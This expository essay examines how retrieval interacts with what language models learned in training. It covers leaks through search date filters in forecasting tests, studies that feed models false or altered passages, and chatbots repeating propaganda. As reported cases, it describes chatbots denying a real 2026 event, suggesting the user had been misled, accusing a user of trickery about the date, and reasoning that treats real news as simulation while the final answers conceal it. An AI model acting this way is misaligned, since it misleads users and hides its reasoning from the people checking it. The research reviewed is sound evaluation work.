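Retrieval is also much easier to correct than fine-tuning. If the jury withdraws Brenner's prize, the developer of a retrieval system can replace one document, while the developer of a fine-tuned model has to overwrite a fact in the weights. *Can AI Chat Replace Traditional Search?* (2026) uses retrieval for an assistant that recommends live events, partly because the catalog kept changing and partly to check the search results separately from what the model wrote about them. Fine-tuning has no intermediate step to inspect.

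This advantage is greatest when the developer controls the documents. An assistant that searches the open web gets corrections only when other people make them, and an outdated page may stay online for years. Correcting a document also works only if the model follows it over what it learned in training.

### Date-limited search

Researchers sometimes want to keep retrieval from supplying a missing fact. To test a forecasting system on past events, they need a model whose training ended before the outcome, and they must also keep the outcome out of the search results. They usually use a search engine's date filter, which is supposed to return only pages from before a chosen day.

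El Lahib and colleagues found that these filters let through a lot of information from after the cutoff date. They took 393 questions from Metaculus, set the cutoff for each to the day it opened, and collected about 100 pages per question through Google. They repeated this with DuckDuckGo for 389 of the questions. A language model then rated how much each page revealed about the answer.

| | Google | DuckDuckGo |
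|---|---|---|
| Pages with any information from after the cutoff | 33.2% | 34.5% |
| Questions with at least one page giving a major clue | 71.0% | 81.2% |
| Questions with at least one page revealing the answer | 41.0% | 54.8% |

The leaks took four main forms:

| Route | Example |
|---|---|
| Someone updates an old page | A database of missile launches from 2017 included launches up to 2023 |
| New material appears beside an old article | An article from 2016 had a link to news of a North Korean launch in December 2023 |
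| The page gives the wrong date | A page "last updated" in 2020 mentioned Finland joining NATO in 2023 |
| A later page leaves something out | A timeline of conflict between the US and Iran up to 2025 listed no war, which answered a question about whether there would be one by 2024 |

Checking a page's printed date would not catch the third kind. The fourth is even harder to catch because no sentence on the page states the answer. A filter that looks for later facts could miss it for the same reason that a training filter misses text from which a model can infer an event.

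Google results for older cutoffs contained later information more often (about 46% of results for questions from 2021, compared with 27% for questions from 2025), probably because the older pages had had more time to change.

The leaks reversed the conclusion of a forecasting test. On the 93 questions from 2025, gpt-oss-120b scored 0.242 with dozens of pages that contained no later information, practically the same as the 0.244 it scored with no pages. All the apparent benefit of search on these questions therefore came from pages that leaked later information, and a researcher who trusted the date filter would have credited the model with skill it did not show. El Lahib and colleagues chose questions for which at least one page revealed the answer, so the result may not hold for forecasting questions in general.

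A safer method is to search a fixed collection of pages saved before the cutoff. Lee, Yang and colleagues describe a benchmark that supplies about 20,000 such documents per question. Even this can leak later information if a live search engine ranks the pages, because today's rankings may reflect what people have found important since the cutoff. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) suggests instead keeping a searchable index of good web pages for each period, which would avoid this problem.

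Another approach is to screen the results of an ordinary search. *OracleProto* (2026) describes a test in which a dedicated filter removed pages with later information before the forecasting model read them. The researchers sampled 10,000 results that had passed the filter and found leaks in 137, or 1.37%. Human reviewers agreed that all 137 contained leaks and found none among 1,000 of the results marked clean.

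This is a great improvement on the one page in three that El Lahib and colleagues found, although the two studies define a leak differently. But a forecasting system may read many results for one question. If leaks occurred independently at a rate of 1.37%, a system that read 50 results would have an even chance of meeting at least one:

$$1 - (1 - 0.0137)^{50} \approx 0.50$$

Leaks probably cluster on heavily covered events, so some questions would have several and many would have none. A researcher therefore can't tell from the average rate whether a particular forecast is free of leaks, and *OracleProto* recommends examining individual cases as well.

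## When retrieved text contradicts what the model learned

Replacing a document corrects a model's answer only if the model follows the new document over its parametric knowledge, or memory. Sometimes it should, as in an example about the men's football World Cup from *Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026). A model trained before the 2026 final learned that Argentina are the champions, and a report that Spain beat them should override that. But if a search returns a page that lists Alf Landon as the winner of the 1936 election, the model should keep answering "Roosevelt."

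The two cases can be hard for the model to distinguish. In both, a retrieved page contradicts an answer that the training text supported many times. Researchers call this a knowledge conflict.

### Swapping the answer in a passage

The classic experiment creates the conflict on purpose. Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, took questions whose answers were names, dates or numbers, each with a passage containing the answer. Software replaced every mention of the answer with something else, usually of the same type. In one passage, the United States declared war on Taiwan in 1917 instead of on Germany. The researchers kept only questions that the model had answered correctly from the original passage, and calculated a memorization ratio:

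$$M_R = \frac{p_o}{p_o + p_s}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of questions for which the model still gives the original answer, and $p_s$ is the share for which it gives the substitute. If these are 20% and 50%, and the other 30% of answers match neither, the ratio is 20/70, or about 29%.

Longpre and colleagues fine-tuned models with 60 million to 11 billion parameters on questions from Google searches, then tested them with passages in which the answer had been changed. They counted the times a model gave either the original answer or the changed one, and calculated the share that were the original. On familiar questions, this ratio rose from under 15% for the smallest model to at least 50% for the largest. Much of the effect involved answers the models had seen in fine-tuning. In one comparison, the ratio was 29.5% on the fine-tuning questions but only 1.5% on new questions whose answers had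 not appeared in fine-tuning.

The less often the passages used in fine-tuning contained the answer, the more the model later relied on memory, presumably because it had learned to answer without the passages. *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022) reports a ratio below 3.6% on the same kind of question for a model trained with many passages at once.

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, argued that making a passage false by swapping words leaves clues to the original. If "London" replaces "Washington D.C." in a sentence about the American capital, the sentence may still mention the Washington Monument. They instead had ChatGPT write coherent false passages, and models usually followed them. With two such passages in the prompt, the memorization ratio, which measures how often a model kept its original answer rather than adopting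 the false one, was 3.7% for ChatGPT and 8.9% for GPT-4.

The ratio rose sharply when the prompt also included support for the remembered answer. With one passage on each side, it was 43% for ChatGPT and 65% for GPT-4. Xie and colleagues call this confirmation bias. But the supporting passage was the model's own earlier explanation of its answer, so familiar wording may have contributed to the rise.

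### Confidence and the size of the change

In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) varied how wrong a document was, from slightly wrong to absurd, and measured how sure the model was of its own answer. They collected 1,294 questions on subjects such as drug doses, sports records and recent news, then altered the answer in each document by different amounts. They multiplied some numbers by factors from 0.1 to 10, moved years by up to a century, and changed names to similar or comical ones.

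Without a document, GPT-4o gave 20 milligrams as the maximum daily dose of olanzapine, an antipsychotic, for treating agitation. When given a document, it used the document's figure if that was 30 (the correct dose) or 45, but still answered 20 if the document listed 3, 12 or 300. Across the questions, models followed a document less often the further it departed from the reference answer. This offers some protection against absurd errors, but a small error in a dose can still be dangerous.

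The model's confidence in its answer had a similar effect. Wu and colleagues estimated confidence from the token probabilities of the answer the model gave without a document. For every 10-percentage-point increase in probability, the model was 1 to 4.5 percentage points less likely to follow the document, depending on the subject.

When a model remembered the correct answer and the document was wrong, GPT-4o adopted the document's error 61% of the time, compared with 31% for Claude Opus. When only the document was correct, both models followed it about 90% of the time. Claude Opus was therefore better at rejecting false documents and about as good at accepting true ones.

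### How newer models respond

Recent models almost always repeat a false statement placed directly above a question. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) tested five models on 450 questions, mostly about creative works. Each question followed a single false sentence, such as one naming the wrong director of a film. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the false answer 99.1% of the time, and GPT-5.5 did so 98.4% of the time.

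These rates fell to 85.1% and 84.0% when each model first answered from memory and the next message then presented the sentence as a new source that disagreed. In this version, all five models kept their original answers more often for popular subjects.

The first pair of figures probably overstates how readily the models would accept a claim on a web page, because the sentence had no source and a model could reasonably treat it and the question as a reading exercise. Telling the models to use their own knowledge reduced the rate of false answers to between 6% and 71%, depending on the model.

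Fouilhé and colleagues tested 31 open models, mainly with false statements about capitals, and found even greater sensitivity to wording. Larger models tended to keep the true capital more often, but post-training had no consistent effect. It raised the rate by 41 percentage points in one version of Mistral's Ministral-3 and lowered it by 14 in another. In Qwen3-14B, changing only the phrasing of the question shifted reliance on memory by as much as 95 points, so one prompt is a poor guide to how a model generally handles conflicts.

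Repeating a new fact is also easier than reasoning from it, so a model that can repeat a correction may still fail to apply it. In *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?*, Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder (2025) gave models premises such as heavy rain causing deserts to expand, then asked whether heavy rain promotes cactus growth. GPT-4o and GPT-5 scored close to the 50% expected from guessing when the premise contradicted what they had learned, and 90% or more when the premise agreed. Some of the premises are odd enough that a careful reader might reject them too.

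Facts that change may be especially hard to override, though they are the most likely to need updating. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) reports that changeability predicted resistance to a contradicting passage more consistently than popularity did. Jeripity Venkata found no effect from a related measure, how often people had edited a subject's database entry, but the authors and directors in those questions rarely change.

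### Denying recent events

Every model has a training cutoff, so these conflicts usually come from later events. A model trained on text up to 2024 may have learned who led a country but nothing about that person's removal in 2026. If a user asks about the removal and the model does not search, it may answer that it did not happen.

In January 2026, US forces captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. Wired questioned several chatbots about it within hours and reported their answers in *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro. ChatGPT Disagrees*. ChatGPT answered, "That didn't happen." Claude also denied the event at first, citing its January 2025 cutoff, but then searched the web and summarized the morning's news with links to its sources.

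The *Columbia Journalism Review* article *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don't They?* (2026) disputed that the cutoff explained ChatGPT's answer. It reported that researchers at Columbia's Tow Center asked ChatGPT the same question two days after the raid, and this time it searched and answered correctly. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so the difference probably came from the automated decision about whether to search. Perplexity, which had also denied the capture, told Wired that its system had flagged the question as likely fraud.

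OpenAI's *Does ChatGPT tell the truth?* lists the cutoff as a limitation and search as a way to get current information. CJR argues that when a company advertises live search, failing to use it for a plain news question is a product defect. That seems fair, since the user cannot control whether the model searches and may not know that the answer came from old training data. The denials were also worse than an admission of ignorance, because both ChatGPT and Perplexity suggested that the user had fallen for misinformation.

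Models have also denied the current date. In November 2025, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tested Google's Gemini 3 before its release. The model's pretraining data ended in 2024, and it had no internet connection at first. According to Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025*, it accused Karpathy of trickery when he gave the correct year, then accepted the date and apologized once it could search.

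A model can apparently use a search result without treating it as true. In *Gemini's Hypothetical Present*, a blog post from February 2026, a user describes the written reasoning of Gemini 3 Pro with search switched on. The reasoning treated real news from 2026 as satire or a simulation, and real models such as GPT-5.2 as speculation. The final answers were nearly always reasonable, so anyone who read only those would have missed the problem. These are one user's examples and don't show how often this happens.

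### Training models to follow the text

Longpre and colleagues reduced the model's reliance on memory by fine-tuning it on additional passages altered to contain a substitute answer, which they counted as correct. The memorization ratio on the fine-tuning questions fell from 29.5% to 2.6%. The training also raised accuracy on unaltered questions from a separate news collection from 21.4% to 25.8%.

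Instruction tuning, which trains a model on requests and good replies, often makes models rely less on supplied text, according to work by Goyal and others that Yamin and colleagues cite. A plausible reason is that a model can learn many replies without using the text supplied with them.

*Context-Informed Grounding Supervision* (2025) changes instruction tuning by placing a relevant document before each reply. As in loss masking, the model reads the document, but the loss covers only the reply:

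$$L = -\sum_{t \in \text{reply}} \log P(t \mid \text{request}, \text{document}, \text{earlier reply tokens})$$

When the researchers included the document's tokens in the loss, the model relied more on memory. The method raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B from 60.7% to 72.3% on a set of questions with conflicting passages. But the model gradually forgot some of what it already knew, so the researchers suggest switching to an ordinary instruction-tuned model when no document is available.

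Neither method teaches a model when to ignore a document, because a model can do well on both by following whatever it reads. In Longpre and colleagues' altered examples, the right answer was always the one in the passage, and the second method always supplied relevant text.

Adding false documents to the training data, with the true answer as the target, would not be enough. If true and false documents look alike, the model can distinguish them only by checking them against its memory. It would then also learn to reject accurate news that conflicts with its memory. The examples would need some other clue, such as the date or the publisher.

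Yamin and colleagues' results also suggest that this skill is hard to teach. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on 160 examples of reasoning from new premises barely helped when the premise contradicted what the model had learned. Similar training made Llama 3.1 8B less accurate when the premise was irrelevant.

### When the document is false

A model that always follows retrieved documents will repeat their errors, even if it has no false beliefs in its weights, unlike the models trained on synthetic documents. *DenialRAG* (2026) describes a general tendency to follow coherent, authoritative-looking passages, though stronger or newer models may resist them more.

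NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tests public chatbots on false claims in the news. According to beSpacific's *Chatbots Spread Falsehoods 35% of the Time*, the share of responses that repeated such claims rose from 18% in August 2024 to 35% in August 2025. Over the same period, refusals fell from 31% to zero as the chatbots gained live web access.

NewsGuard counts every response as false, a refusal or a correction, so corrections must have risen too, from 51% to 65%. But when the chatbots did answer, they were wrong more often. Excluding refusals, 26% of answers (18/69) were false in 2024 and 35% in 2025. Web access may have contributed to this, but the newly answered questions could also have been harder.

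A later test had more encouraging results. For NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), journalists and NewsGuard researchers chose 15 false stories spread by Russia, China, Iran or actors aligned with them. They asked six chatbots with web access about each story twice, once neutrally and once as if it were true. On average, the chatbots corrected the falsehood about three-quarters of the time. All six rejected the premise when asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled.

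The chatbots left falsehoods unchallenged less often than ordinary search results did. The AI summaries that appear above search results did worse than both, and Microsoft Bing's summaries failed to correct most of the falsehoods. Google objected that the questions were unrepresentative and that many failed responses still contained useful context. The test used different stories and scoring from the 2025 audit, so it is unclear how much chatbots improved.

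The accuracy of a model's answers probably depends a great deal on the available sources. In NPR's test, Claude cited state-aligned sites more often when it failed than when it succeeded. Those sites may have misled it, or the stories it got wrong may have had little reliable coverage. NPR also cites a working paper by Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich, which found more inaccurate answers where questionable sources were plentiful and reliable ones were scarce.

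Breaking news often fits that description. A June 2025 audit by NewsGuard (2025) found that the most widely repeated falsehood was that a Chinese military plane had flown to Iran during the war between Iran and Israel. Publishing a correction does not always solve the problem. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking organization, got false answers from several models both before and after it published articles on the claims.

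### Rules for choosing between source and memory

*Seeing through the Conflict* (2026) describes current methods for handling these conflicts as biased toward either the document or the model's memory. The simplest methods rely on instructions in the prompt. Wu and colleagues tried a strict instruction to use only the document and a loose one that let the model use its own judgment. With the loose instruction, GPT-4 followed the document less often, especially when it had been confident in its own answer.

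They also tested a rule based on token probabilities. The model answers once with the document and once without it, and the software keeps the answer with the higher average probability. Because documents generally make models more confident, a second version ranks each probability against those of other answers given under the same condition, with or without a document, and keeps the answer with the higher percentile. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 61.5% to 69.3% with the first version and to 75.4% with the second.

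These scores give equal weight to conflicts where only the document is right and conflicts where only memory is right. The published figures imply that the percentile rule reduced the adoption of false documents from 61% to about 21%, but increased the rejection of true ones from 4% to about 17%. If answers matching neither source are equally common in both kinds of conflict, the rule gains about 0.41 correct answers per false document and loses about 0.13 per true one. When a share *q* of the conflicting documents are false, it helps only if

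$$0.41q > 0.13(1-q), \quad \text{or} \quad q > 0.24$$

The rule could therefore be useful when the retrieved text comes from an unreliable part of the web and harmful when it comes from a well-kept company database. It also has a problem with facts that have changed, because a model's confidence that Argentina are the world champions reflects how well it learned the old result, not whether the result still holds.

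Giving a model more documents has mixed effects. When Wu and colleagues added four similar documents to each prompt, GPT-4o adopted the false answer in 38% of cases instead of 58%, but Claude Opus adopted a correct answer in only 78% of cases instead of 90%. Xie and colleagues found that models tend to give the answer supported by the majority of passages, which is risky when many sites repeat the same false story.

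Dates could help separate the two cases. If a page is newer than the model's cutoff and concerns something that changes, such as who holds a sporting title, the model should usually favor the page. It should give its memory much more weight for a fact that doesn't change, such as the result of the 1936 election. But a page's date can be wrong, and a recent page can still make false claims.

For recent events, checking who published a claim is probably more useful to a model than comparing the claim with what it learned in training. In NPR's test, when researchers asked how many people had signed a petition against Taiwan's president, ChatGPT warned that the reported numbers seemed to come from Chinese state media and affiliated accounts. The model still relies on its training to know who runs a news outlet, but that knowledge usually goes out of date more slowly than the news.
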